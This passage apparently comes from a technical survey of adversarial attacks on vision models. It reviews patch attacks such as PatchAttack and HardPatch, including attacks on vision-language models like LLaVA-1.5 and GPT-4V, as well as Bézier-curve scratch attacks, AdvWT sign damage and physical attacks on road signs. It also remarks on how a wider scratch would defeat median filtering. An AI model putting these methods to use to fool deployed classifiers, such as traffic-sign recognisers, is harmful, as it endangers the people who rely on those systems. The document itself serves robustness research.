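Without gradients, an attacker would have to find 1,200 colour values for a 20-by-20 patch by trial. Limiting each patch to one colour simplifies the search. Yang and colleagues credit the first black-box patch attack to Fawzi and Frossard, who covered parts of a picture with single-colour rectangles and searched at random for their positions and shapes.

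A plain rectangle can hide the evidence for "stop" but adds no evidence for "speed limit", so Yang and colleagues prepared a dictionary of textures that resemble each class. They ran ImageNet training pictures through VGG19, a public network, and recorded which of its features tended to occur together. These records describe a texture but not its location in the picture. The researchers sorted the records for each of the 1,000 classes into 30 groups and generated one texture image from each group.

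Their attack, PatchAttack, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a small neural network called an agent learns from rewards:

1. The agent picks five numbers. Two give the patch's position, one picks a texture, and two say which part of that texture to cut out.
2. The attacker pastes the cut-out onto the picture and queries the target model.
3. The agent receives a reward based on the scores. In a targeted attack this is the logarithm of the target class's probability.
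4. The attacker updates the agent so that choices with high rewards become more likely, and repeats the process.
5. If one patch isn't enough, the attacker trains a new agent to add another and leaves the earlier ones in place.

The results below are for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. All the untargeted attacks shown reduced the network's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.4% or less, so it is more useful to compare them by the area they cover and the number of queries they use.

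| Attack | Area, untargeted | Queries, untargeted | Success, targeted | Area, targeted | Queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, random search | 18.05% | 10,000 | 23.2% | 71.54% | 50,000 |
| Coloured rectangles, learned search | 5.41% | 9,681 | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Textured squares of 2% each | 3.10% | 983 | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| Textured squares of 4% each | 5.06% | 1,137 | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
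| Textured squares of 10% each | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 15.36% | 3,747 |

Targeted attacks worked better with textured patches. Grey rectangles produced the target class less than a quarter of the time, even though they covered more than 70% of the average image. The attacker could also use larger squares to reduce the number of queries.

The savings in queries are less clear, because the drop from 9,681 queries to 983 doesn't measure the search method alone. The random search always used its full budget and then picked the best result. The attack with coloured rectangles had a penalty for area in its reward, so shrinking the rectangles could still raise the reward after the network had given a wrong answer. The textured attack stopped as soon as it succeeded. It also used a dictionary built from the target's own training data and a public network, the kind of head start that Suya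 and colleagues warned about.

ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape, which could explain why the attack works. To check this, Yang and colleagues tested the attack on a network that its developers had trained on pictures with randomly altered textures to make it rely on shape. Targeted attacks still succeeded 96.3% to 100% of the time, so either the training had not removed the reliance on texture or the attack doesn't depend on it.

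Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, starts with a random pattern in a square at a random position. At each step it either moves the square or repaints part of it in an extreme colour, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the margin loss falls. It needs neither a dictionary nor an agent. The search inside the square resembles Square Attack, except that every pixel outside the square stays the same.

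With the same limit of 10,000 queries per image, PatchAttack succeeded on more images than Patch-RS with its 20-by-20 patch, but PatchAttack's patches covered about four times the area. PatchAttack could also use several patches per image, up to eight when each covered 2% of the image.

### Building a patch from text alone

A vision-language model usually returns a sentence and no scores. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, which uses only that sentence. A sentence gives the attacker more information than a class label, because it can change a little or a lot. The attacker runs CLIP's text encoder on their own computer to measure how similar two sentences are, and can use that similarity much like a score.

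The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. They black out one cell at a time, query the model, and rank the cells by how much the output text changes.
2. They fill the highest-ranked cell with random noise and try 200 small random changes to it. They average the changes that moved the text in the right direction and take a step that way. They repeat this up to 100 times.
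3. If the text still hasn't changed enough, they keep the altered cell and start on the next one, up to a maximum of four.

A targeted attack succeeds when the output's similarity to the attacker's chosen text, such as "Unknown", exceeds 0.8. An untargeted attack succeeds when the output's similarity to the original falls below 0.6.

Working on one cell makes the search much easier. In a picture the size of the stop-sign photograph, a cell contains 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, while the whole picture contains 150,528. By the earlier estimate for random directions, √(n/d), 200 trials would give a cosine with the true gradient of about 0.26 for one cell and 0.04 for the whole picture. Both figures would be lower in practice because the attacker here records only whether each change helped, but searching one cell would still be easier.

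Ai and colleagues compared HardPatch with attacks that have different levels of access:

| Attack | Access | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | White-box | 0.91 | 10 |
| Natural evolution strategies | Scores | 0.72 | More than 1,000 |
| Noise over the whole picture | Text only | 0.69 | 300 |
| HardPatch | Text only | 0.81 | 150 |

HardPatch beat whole-image noise with half the queries, but its average of 150 queries is hard to believe. Ranking the cells takes 49 queries and a single optimization step takes another 200, so the average could be 150 only if many attacks ended before completing one step. Ai and colleagues' control makes that unlikely. When they only blacked out the cells, the output of LLaVA-1.5 had an average similarity of 0.463 to the target text, far below 0.8. With the optimized noise, it reached 0.865.

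The comparison of sizes also has a problem. Ai and colleagues gave both attacks the same limit of 16/255, which makes sense for faint noise over a whole picture, but it is less clear how it applies to a cell whose contents the attacker has replaced. With its limit raised to 64/255, whole-image noise did about as well as HardPatch but was easy to see.

The control does show that HardPatch isn't simply hiding objects, and the ranking clearly helps. When the attacker chose cells in random order, the average similarity for LLaVA-1.5 on image classification fell from 0.875 to 0.729. Against the closed models GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, the averages were 0.759 and 0.772, just short of the attack's threshold for success.

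### When several patches stop being partial

HardPatch adds cells until it succeeds, so the share of the picture it changes depends on how stubborn the model is. The table shows the average similarity to the target text on image classification:

| Maximum number of cells | Share of picture | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.678 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.749 | 0.757 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.822 | 0.861 |
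| 4 | 8.2% | 0.862 | 0.875 |

On average, both models needed at least three cells to pass the 0.8 threshold. Four cells cover about ten times the area of a 20-by-20 patch on the stop-sign photograph, but they leave more than 90% of the picture unchanged, so this is still a partial-image attack. A finer 9-by-9 grid reduces the area of four cells to 4.9% of the picture, and the average for LLaVA-1.5 was still 0.861.

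Without the maximum, however, HardPatch could change all 49 cells, which would make it a full-image attack. PatchAttack's ten squares of 10% each could also cover the whole image in principle, although the average was about 15%. Whether such an attack is partial therefore depends on its maximum. HardPatch's cells don't have to touch each other, so strictly speaking it often makes several patches instead of one.

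### Was HardPatch the first?

Ai and colleagues compare their attack with existing ones, including Anydoor, which targets large vision-language models and which they describe as patch-based. This contradicts their claim that nobody had yet investigated patch attacks on such models. Two papers on infrared images from earlier in 2026 also attacked some of the same families of models, including BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5.

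*InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a patch that looks like a QR code. It covers 37 by 37 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 2.7% of the area. Three corner squares are fixed, and the attacker optimizes the other cells using gradients, with a penalty that pushes them towards black or white. The attacker chooses the patch's position by testing a plain grey square at 16 places along the image's edges and picking the one that most weakens the correct class. The attack is white-box and targets CLIP-style encoders. It lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 98.67% to 0.70%, but left EVA-CLIP's at 62.40%.

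Li and colleagues then gave the altered pictures to captioning models. They used GPT-5.4 to score how closely each caption matched the clean picture's caption, with 100 as a perfect match. Scores fell by 7.5 to 33 points, depending on the model.

Most of this fall in caption scores may have little to do with transfer. An older infrared attack, AdvIC, lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 11.82 points, compared with 97.97 for InfraQR. Yet it damaged LLaVA-1.5's captions almost as much, with scores of 81.97 after AdvIC and 76.96 after InfraQR, and it damaged LLaVA-1.6's captions slightly more than InfraQR did. A likely reason is that the caption changes whenever something odd appears in the picture.

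The question-answering results are more convincing. InfraQR lowered accuracy by 11.1 to 16.6 percentage points, while the other patterns lowered it by at most 10.2. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, InfraQR reduced accuracy from 68.9% to 52.9%. The attacker needed the question and its correct answer to compute these patches. Li and colleagues call the captioning and question-answering models black-box, but they compute each patch on an image encoder that matches the target model's, which is closer to grey-box access as defined earlier.

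In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a grey patch covering about 5% of the picture to make models report a giraffe. They had white-box access to ten models adapted to infrared images, and tested them on 300 ordinary photographs that another model had converted to an infrared style. Targeted success ranged from 86% for BLIP-2 to 100% for three of the models. LLaVA-1.5 correctly reported no giraffe in 286 of the clean pictures, and the attack changed its answer to "yes" on all 286. Unoptimized grey patches never made the models report a giraffe.

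Hu and colleagues did not test whether their patches transfer to other models, and they say their results do not establish black-box transfer. The high success rates therefore apply only to an attacker who has the target model.

InfraQR and InfraPatch rule out HardPatch as the first patch attack on vision-language models. Both need gradients from some model, though, so Ai and colleagues could still be right in their narrower claim that HardPatch is the first to rely only on the target's text output.

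### A patch is a shape

Rao et al., Li et al., and Hu et al. all write their attacks with the mask formula given earlier, which also fits PatchAttack and HardPatch. The attacks differ in how the attacker finds the mask and the pattern, which depends on the attacker's access to the model. Guesmi et al. define patch attacks by the localized region they change, without mentioning what the attacker knows.

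Papers can therefore give the same attack different access labels. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending against patches, lists Brown and colleagues' attack and LaVAN as white-box and PatchAttack as black-box. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, says that Brown and colleagues' patch works in both settings. Both descriptions are correct. Brown and colleagues needed gradients to compute the patch, but they point out that an attacker could share the finished pattern online for others to print. Someone who uses it against an unfamiliar classifier is carrying out a black-box attack.

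## Scratch attacks

A scratch attack differs from a patch attack in the shape of its mask. The attacker may change only the pixels along thin lines or curves, so the result looks as if someone had drawn on the picture with a coloured pen. Jere and colleagues presented the first version in 2019, and Giulivi and colleagues presented a stronger one in 2022. Both versions assume an attacker who can read the model's scores but not its parameters.

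Thin curves suit an attacker because a few numbers describe a whole curve, which makes it easier to search for one that works. Someone could also, in principle, copy a curve onto a real sign with a marker or a spray can, whereas they would have to print a patch as a sticker.

### Nine numbers for a curve

The scratches in the 2022 paper are quadratic Bézier curves, a kind of curve common in computer graphics. Three control points, P₀, P₁ and P₂, determine the path:

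B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2(1 − t)t P₁ + t²P₂, with t running from 0 to 1

The curve starts at P₀ and ends at P₂. It bends towards the middle point P₁ but doesn't normally pass through it. For example, let P₀ = (60, 150), P₁ = (112, 40) and P₂ = (164, 150) in the stop-sign photograph, counting pixels from the top left corner. The curve starts at the lower left, rises to (112, 95) at t = 0.5, and comes back down on the right, so it gets only halfway to P₁.

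Nine numbers describe the scratch, six for the control points and three for the colour. Every pixel on the curve has the same colour, which must be one of the eight extreme colours that Sparse-RS also uses. The curve is one pixel wide.

Nine numbers describe a scratch of any length, so three scratches take 27 numbers, even if they cover 400 pixels. The any-pixel version of Sparse-RS uses five numbers per pixel, two for position and three for colour, so 400 pixels take 2,000 numbers, about 74 times as many.

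Jere and colleagues used a slightly more general curve with a tenth number, a weight that controls how strongly P₁ bends it. They also tried straight lines, which take seven numbers.

### Clipping the curve and improving it

Giulivi and colleagues leave the choice of curve to a gradient-free optimizer, a program that proposes numbers and learns from the results:

1. The optimizer proposes nine numbers for each scratch.
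2. The attacker clips each curve to a pixel limit and, if there is one, a target region such as the surface of the stop sign.
3. They draw the clipped curves on the picture, query the model and calculate the margin loss.
4. If the loss is negative, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise they pass the loss to the optimizer, which uses it to choose its next proposal.

To clip a curve, the attacker follows it from P₀ to the first pixel inside the target region, then keeps pixels from there until the curve leaves the region or reaches the limit. Suppose a curve crosses 170 pixels, the first 20 on the background and the rest on the sign. With a limit of 133 pixels, the attacker drops the first 20, keeps the next 133 and drops the last 17. If a curve leaves the sign and comes back, the attacker keeps only the first stretch, even if the second is longer.

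Clipping works neatly because any piece of a quadratic Bézier curve is itself a quadratic Bézier curve. The piece between t = a and t = b starts at B(a), ends at B(b), and has this middle control point:

(1 − a)(1 − b)P₀ + (a + b − 2ab)P₁ + abP₂

In the example above, keeping the middle half of the curve (a = 0.25, b = 0.75) gives a shorter arch from about (86, 109) to (138, 109), with its control point at about (112, 81). A clipped scratch therefore still takes nine numbers.

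The attacker clips each proposed scratch to the limits and reports the clipped scratch's loss to the optimizer as the loss of the original proposal. The attacker can therefore use any standard optimizer without adapting it.

### The 2019 results and the displayable range

The abstract of the 2019 paper gives targeted success rates of 98.77% on ImageNet and 97.20% on CIFAR-10. Both rates come from attacks in the "network domain", where pixel values could go below 0 or above 1, as in the unrestricted version of LaVAN.

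In these tests, Jere and colleagues placed up to four curves at random, kept them fixed, and searched for a separate colour for each pixel. When they later clipped the colour values to the displayable range, the network returned to the correct label on 66% of the successful ImageNet attacks. About a third would still have caused some error as ordinary images.

They also ran tests in which the pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. Here the attacker searched for the position of each scratch and gave it a single colour. The table shows the success rates, in percent, against ResNet-50 networks:

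| Scratches | CIFAR-10, curves | CIFAR-10, straight lines | ImageNet, curves | ImageNet, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.25 | 61.1 | Not given | Not given |
| 2 | 86.5 | 75.39 | 70 | 33 |
| 3 | 92.06 | 83.33 | 73 | 42 |

The attacks were targeted on CIFAR-10 but untargeted on ImageNet, because targeted attacks there still hadn't converged after several hundred rounds of search. The paper's text gives conflicting figures for two straight lines on ImageNet, 60% in one place and 30% in another.

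The ImageNet attacks were also slow. Attacks with three curves needed an average of 21,988 queries. One likely reason is that the search maximized the entropy of the scores, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the classes. This makes the network less certain but doesn't directly reward a wrong answer. If "stop" had a score of 0.02 and every other class had less, the entropy would be high, but the label would still be correct. The 2022 paper uses the margin loss instead.

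Allowing values outside the displayable range could make the attack less successful. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate from 66.25% to 52.18% when the attacker searched for the position of one curve. The larger search space still included every displayable scratch, so the search must have been less effective there.

The difficulty of a targeted attack also depended on the source and target classes. With fixed scratches and unrestricted values on CIFAR-10, getting a dog classified as a cat took 677 queries on average, while getting a car classified as a deer took 6,393. Jere and colleagues suspect that attacks between similar classes are easier, but a standard measure of how closely the class names are related only partly explained the pattern.

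The paper compares scratches with the one-pixel attack on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. One curve succeeded on 75.79% of pictures with up to 2,500 queries, while one pixel succeeded on 5.63% with up to 20,000. Because the scratch covered about 39 pixels, or 3.78% of the picture, the comparison is a poor test of whether a curve is a better shape than scattered pixels.

### Scratches, patches and scattered pixels

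The 2022 paper makes a better comparison because it allows attacks with different shapes about the same number of pixels. On ImageNet, Giulivi and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with three scratches of up to 133 pixels each, or 399 in total. The scratches succeeded on 97.9% of images, compared with 79.5% for Patch-RS, which used a 20-by-20 patch. They changed only 331.9 pixels on average because many were shorter than the limit, while the patch always uses all 400.

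The paper's comparison of query counts is misleading. Its table gives an average of 302 queries for the scratches and 2,808 for Patch-RS, but the average for the scratches covers only the pictures on which the attack succeeded. The figure for Patch-RS comes from Croce and colleagues, who average over all pictures. A failed attack uses all 10,000 permitted queries, which raises their average considerably. Another row of the same table has a success rate of 40.6% and a median of 10,000 queries, which makes sense only if failures are included.

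The correction is simple. If q is the average number of queries for a successful Patch-RS attack, then:

0.795q + 0.205 × 10,000 = 2,808

This gives q ≈ 953. Patch-RS therefore needed about three times as many queries per success as the scratches, not nine.

Counting failures for both attacks raises the average for the scratches to about 506, and Patch-RS then needs between five and six times as many. This comparison is fairer because an average over successes leaves out the fifth of the pictures on which Patch-RS failed, presumably the more difficult ones.

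The table's figures for the other attacks include the same correction, except for PatchAttack's. Its average can't be converted this way because the attack can stop before using all its queries. "Patch with estimated gradient" is a black-box version of Rao and colleagues' attack.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Success | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
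| Patch with estimated gradient | 400 | 40.6% | About 2,290 | 6,870 |
| PatchAttack, one patch | 400 | 49.0% | Unknown | 5,722 |
| Patch-RS | 400 | 79.5% | About 953 | 2,808 |
| Three scratches | Up to 399 | 97.9% | 302 | About 506 |
| Any-pixel | 400 | 99.9% | 154 | About 164 |
| One scratch | Up to 50 | 55.8% | 866 | About 4,900 |
| Any-pixel | 50 | 83.9% | 1,899 | About 3,200 |

At 50 pixels, a successful scratch attack took fewer than half as many queries as a successful any-pixel attack. But the scratch attack failed so often that, with failures included, it used about 50% more queries.

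The any-pixel attack may also be stronger than the last row suggests. Croce and colleagues reported 94.6% success on a ResNet-50 under the same pixel and query limits, and their figures work out to about 670 queries per success. Neither paper explains the difference.

Giulivi and colleagues think a 50-pixel scratch is too short to show the typical features of a scratch. They also consider the comparison with scattered pixels unfair, since an attacker who can place every pixel freely has far more options. Requiring the pixels to form lines lowers the success rate very little at 400 pixels but a great deal at 50.

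### Is it the shape or the search?

Giulivi and colleagues attribute the success of their attack to the small number of parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because the any-pixel attack has far more parameters and did slightly better with fewer queries. Their own tests suggest that the optimizer matters a great deal. With three scratches each time, the success rate was:

| Optimizer | Success |
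|---|---|
| Random search | 83.6% |
| Particle swarm optimization | 90.5% |
| Differential evolution | 93.9% |
| NGO, from the Nevergrad software library | 97.9% |

Patch-RS uses random search. When scratches were optimized with a similar method, they outperformed Patch-RS by only about four percentage points, so most of their lead depended on a better optimizer.

A better optimizer might not help the patch much. Croce and colleagues ran Rao and colleagues' attack with full access to the gradient, and a 20-by-20 patch succeeded against ResNet on only 82.2% of pictures. If even a white-box attacker does little better than Patch-RS, the square shape may be limiting the attack on that network. Unlike a patch, which has to stay in one place, scratches can cross several parts of an object. Their small number of parameters probably helps as well, since methods such as differential evolution are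 harder to use when they have to choose the 1,200 colour values of a 20-by-20 patch.

The exact form of the curve mattered little in the 2022 tests. Three straight lines succeeded on 96.3% of pictures, and more complicated curves did no better than quadratic ones. A weaker search may therefore explain the large gap between lines and curves on ImageNet in 2019.

Colour mattered more. Success fell from 97.9% to 92.4% with shades of grey and to 87.7% with colours already present in the picture. An attacker would still need only one pen, because using one bright colour for all three scratches lowered success only to 97.6%.

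Adding a second scratch had the most effect. A single scratch with a limit of 400 pixels succeeded on 89.6% of pictures and changed 186.7 pixels on average. Two scratches of up to 200 pixels succeeded on 96.6%, and increasing the number from three to five made no difference.

### Traffic signs and a commercial captioning service

For a more realistic test, Giulivi and colleagues used TSRD, a collection of 6,164 traffic-sign images in 58 classes. In more than 100 images, they marked the visible surface of the sign by hand and restricted the attack to it. The target was a ResNet-50 with 98% accuracy. They also modified Patch-RS so that its patch stayed on the sign.

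Three scratches succeeded on every image, and the patch succeeded on 97.5% of them. The scratches needed a mean of 68 queries and a median of 6, compared with a mean of 366 and a median of 195 for the patch.

Six tries give an optimizer very little information, so if half the signs are misclassified by then, random scratches must work quite often. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 11%. The classifier seems to be fragile under bright, visible marks in general, which is a different weakness from misclassifying a few rare patterns that a clever search can find.

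Both papers also describe attacks on Microsoft's image-captioning service, which returns a caption and a confidence score. Captions have no margin loss, so the attacker tried to lower the confidence score instead. In the 2019 paper, three scratches lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.25. The service described a passenger jet as people flying kites, and in one case it returned no caption.

For the later paper, Giulivi and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft's captioning service in September 2021. They used a single picture of a plane because the service limited how often they could query it. The caption changed significantly within six tries, and they reported the weakness to Microsoft. This shows that the attack can work on a commercial product, but one picture is not enough to estimate a success rate.

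### Removing a thin line

A median filter easily removes a scratch one pixel wide. It replaces each value with the median of the nine values in the 3-by-3 square around it. If a straight scratch runs through the middle of the square, it accounts for three of those values. The other six come from the background, so the median does too.

Giulivi and colleagues found that this filter restored the correct label on 77.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet pictures. It also blurred ordinary pictures enough to lower the network's accuracy from 76.7% to 73.0%. JPEG compression did less damage to ordinary pictures but restored at most 41.4% of the attacked ones.

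The filter does more harm to small pictures. In the 2019 tests, it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.91% to 80.00% and restored fewer than half of the scratched pictures.

A wider line would get around this defence. A scratch two pixels wide would fill six of the nine pixels in a square centred on one of its pixels, so the filter would keep the scratch colour. A line of spray paint could easily be that wide in a photograph. Giulivi and colleagues tested only one-pixel lines and warn that filtering may fail against extended versions of the attack.

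Defences designed for patches may not work against scratches either. Jere and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with a method that gives a mathematical guarantee against 5-by-5-pixel patches, and then attacked it with scratches. Scratches confined to a square of that size succeeded on 2.2% of pictures, while unrestricted scratches succeeded on 34%. The guarantee depends on the changed pixels being close together, and those in a long scratch aren't. The network was also a weak classifier that got only 36.9% of ordinary pictures right.

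### What "deployable" means

Giulivi and colleagues call their attack deployable, meaning that someone could apply it to a real object. They require the perturbation to change only pixels that belong to the target object and to fit inside one small, connected region.

Under these conditions, full-image and frame attacks are not deployable because they change the background. Scattered pixels do not meet the second condition, even if they all lie on the object. Patches and scratches can meet both conditions.

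Most of the scratch results don't strictly meet both conditions. In the ImageNet tests, the scratches could cross the background, so they didn't have to satisfy the first condition. In the traffic-sign tests, the scratches stayed on the target, but the attack used three separate scratches rather than one connected region. Giulivi and colleagues acknowledge that extra scratches make the attack harder to apply, and they consider up to five acceptable. None of their reported success rates comes from a test that enforced both conditions with a single scratch.

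The conditions also concern only the shape and position of the changed pixels, so an attack can satisfy them and still fail on a real sign. Neither study involved drawing on a real sign, and each scratch had to fool the model in only one image. Giulivi and colleagues leave changes in viewing angle, lighting and background to future work.

Distance alone could make a large difference. Suppose a sign 75 cm wide spans 200 pixels in the photograph, so a one-pixel scratch is 3.75 mm wide. From four times as far away, the sign would span 50 pixels and each pixel would cover 15 mm, so the scratch would fill only a quarter of a pixel's width. Its colour would mix with the red of the sign and lose the brightness and saturation that worked best in the tests.

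### Imitating natural damage

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists Giulivi and colleagues' scratches among physical attacks that alter an object's surface. This describes the aim of the scratches better than it describes the experiments, which used only image files.

Some attacks use light, including laser beams and neon beams. A laser can put a line across a sign without anyone touching it, although such attacks usually need darkness or controlled lighting. When Irshad and colleagues recreated the laser attack digitally, its perturbations were more elongated than those of the other three attacks they measured, but covered about 27% of the image, making them much broader than a scratch.

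The AdvWT attack makes a traffic sign look cracked, faded, rusty or dirty. It uses an image generator trained on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator takes a picture of an undamaged sign and a style code, which is a list of numbers describing the damage, and produces a damaged version of the sign.

The attacker then searches for a style code that fools the classifier. They start with a random code and generate 30 variants, changing each number by up to 10% of its size. They query the classifier with the resulting pictures and continue from the code that most lowers the classifier's confidence. They allow larger changes as the search continues, up to 150% after 15 rounds, and stop as soon as a picture gets the wrong label. The search needs at most about 450 queries. Because the attacker sees only the classifier's scores, this is a score-based black-box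 attack under this report's definitions, although Irshad and colleagues call the access grey-box.

Across eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on an average of 91.41% of images in one set of traffic signs and 93.32% in another, compared with 70.05% and 59.74% for the laser attack. The damage looked fairly natural to 32 people, who gave the attacked signs an average of 3.66 for realism on a five-point scale, compared with 4.17 for real signs and 2.17 for signs with the laser pattern.

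AdvWT changes far more of the image than a scratch does. Its generator redraws the whole image, and about 35% of the pixels changed by more than a fixed threshold. On the stop-sign photograph, that would be about 17,600 pixels, compared with 332 for three scratches. AdvWT has no mask to keep any pixels unchanged, so it is closer to a full-image attack, even though most of the visible damage looks like local wear.

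Irshad and colleagues tested their attack physically, which the scratch studies did not do. They printed a clean "50" speed-limit sign and an attacked version, photographed the two signs indoors and outdoors from different distances and angles, and gave the photographs to a classifier. The classifier misread the attacked sign in the photographs they show. They tested only one kind of sign and report no success rate for the photographs, so the test shows that the attack can still work after printing and photography, but not how often.

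The test also used a printed picture of a whole damaged sign instead of damaging a real one. An attacker would have to replace the sign, cover it with a print, or reproduce the cracks and stains by hand. Natural wear is not optimized to fool a classifier, although Irshad and colleagues present their perturbations as damage that builds up naturally over time. In their test on photographs of signs with real damage, a classifier with no special training still got 90.1% right. Training on AdvWT's artificial damage raised this to 95.4%.

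## Attacks made in the physical world

In a digital attack, the model receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. In a physical attack, the attacker's pattern passes through a printer, a camera and software, so the values the model receives only roughly match the pattern. Suppose the attacker wants to make one pixel of the stop-sign photograph 8 brightness steps redder and its neighbour 8 steps less red. In a file, this takes two edits. On a real sign, the printer has to reproduce a very slight colour difference, the camera has to capture the two points separately, and the software that crops and resizes the picture has to keep them on separate pixels.

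*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes most of these obstacles for road signs. The table shows the stages of an attack, from printing to the system's decision.

| Stage | What goes wrong | What the attack loses |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Printers cannot make some colours and get others slightly wrong | Exact colour |
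| Capture | Distance, blur, sensor noise and compression | Faint changes and fine detail |
| Placement and cropping | The angle varies, pieces go on crooked, and the crop shifts | Alignment |
| Decision | The system combines many pictures of the same object | The benefit of fooling only some of them |

### What survives a printer and a camera

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how effective ordinary digital attacks remain after being printed and photographed, without adapting the attacks to the printer or camera. They perturbed whole ImageNet photographs to attack Inception v3, printed the results on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. Codes in the corners of each sheet let the software straighten the photograph and crop out each picture automatically.

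They compared the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and a "least likely class" method, which takes small steps towards the class that the model considers least probable. They then took the altered pictures that had fooled the model as files and measured the share that it classified correctly after they were printed and photographed. They called this share the destruction rate. Each row below comes from an experiment with 102 randomly chosen pictures, and all the figures except the size of the change are percentages.

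| Method | Largest change, in steps of 255 | Correct as files | Correct as photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| Fast | 2 | 35.3 | 54.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4 | 62.6 | 71.7 |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6 | 68.6 | 82.1 |

The attack that was most effective on digital files with the larger perturbation limit was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

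Photography itself also causes errors. In the first row's experiment, the model got only 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered pictures right, so the attack accounts for about 43 of the 64 percentage points of error. In the last row, the model got 71.6% of such photographs right, so the attack had almost no effect.

To find out which distortions destroy adversarial examples, Kurakin and colleagues applied some of them separately to 1,000 image files. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples made by the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% to 90% of the examples made by iterative methods. Loss of detail therefore seems to harm faint perturbations more than a uniform change in lighting does.

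Choosing pictures on which the digital attack had worked with at least 80% confidence did not reliably help. For the fast method at 16 steps, the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, but for the basic iterative method it rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. Biggio and colleagues' advice to aim for a confident mistake is harder to apply here, because the model's confidence on a single file is a poor guide to how it will classify a photograph.

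*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a similar experiment with a newer phone, in which unadapted attacks did worse. Printing destroyed the perturbations from the fast method and PGD, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. This conflicts with the first row of Kurakin and colleagues' results. The printers or classifiers may have differed, in which case a single destruction rate would be a poor guide to other equipment.

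The same paper also shows that faint perturbations can survive printing and photography if the attacker accounts for both when creating them. The attacker computes the loss from the model's predictions on the photographs, then uses a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back to the file as if printing and photography had changed nothing. With changes limited to between 2 and 16 steps, this often reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero. The same perturbations did poorly as files, so success on a file is neither necessary nor sufficient for success on paper.

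### Allowing for the losses in advance

Most physical attackers make changes that are too large for a camera to miss. This solves the problem of faintness, but not the problems of colour and alignment.

For colour, Eykholt and colleagues use a non-printability score, which Sharif and others had introduced for their adversarial eyeglass frames:

NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p|

The sum runs over the colours p̂ in the pattern, and the product runs over the colours p the printer can make. If a colour in the pattern matches any printable colour, one factor is zero and the colour adds no penalty. For example, if the printer can make only two greys, 0.1 and 0.9, a pattern pixel of 0.9 adds 0.8 × 0 = 0, while one of 0.5 adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The attacker adds this score to the loss, so the search moves towards colours the printer can reproduce.

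Ji and colleagues use a cruder method for the same purpose. They keep most pixel values in their sign patches between 32 and 223, partly because printers reproduce extreme colours badly.

For distance, angle and lighting, the usual remedy is to average the loss over many views, as in Brown and colleagues' patch. Eykholt and colleagues were wary of relying on simulated views alone, which can miss physical effects. They therefore photographed real signs at different distances and angles and in different light, and added random crops and brightness changes by computer. Their method, called RP2, minimises

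λ‖m ⊙ δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(m ⊙ δ)), y*)]

where δ is the perturbation, m the mask and y* the target class. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and λ sets how much that matters. E averages over the views xᵢ. For each view, Tᵢ transforms the perturbation in the same way as the sign, so that it turns when the sign turns. This last detail keeps the pattern attached to the sign during the computation, as it will be on the street.

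### Covering a whole picture or a whole sign

Physical attacks can also perturb the full image. Kurakin and colleagues did this by perturbing every part of their photographs before printing them, and automatic cropping ensured that the classifier received only the print. If the same print hung on a wall and the camera captured the room as well, the perturbation would cover only part of the camera image. A physical attacker can choose how much of an object to change, but often can't control how much of the camera image the object fills.

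The sign posters that Eykholt and colleagues made fall between full-image and partial-image attacks. They printed a full-size stop sign with a subtle perturbation over its entire surface and none on the background, which makes it a partial-image attack by the mask definition. They photographed the poster from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in all 15 photographs, with an average confidence of about 81%.

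A second poster showed a right-turn sign with only the arrow altered, and the attack used a stronger penalty on the size of the change. The classifier labeled the sign "stop", the target class, in 11 of the 15 positions. In the other four it was still wrong, mostly labeling the sign "added lane", another warning sign that looks similar.

Light can also cover a large area. Ji and colleagues list attacks that use projectors, lasers, neon light, reflected light and shadows. These attacks leave no trace when they end, but most need equipment and suitable lighting. Light also restricts the perturbation in a way that ink does not, because a projector can only brighten a surface and a shadow can only darken it. An attacker who relies on one of them can't follow the gradient where it points the other way.

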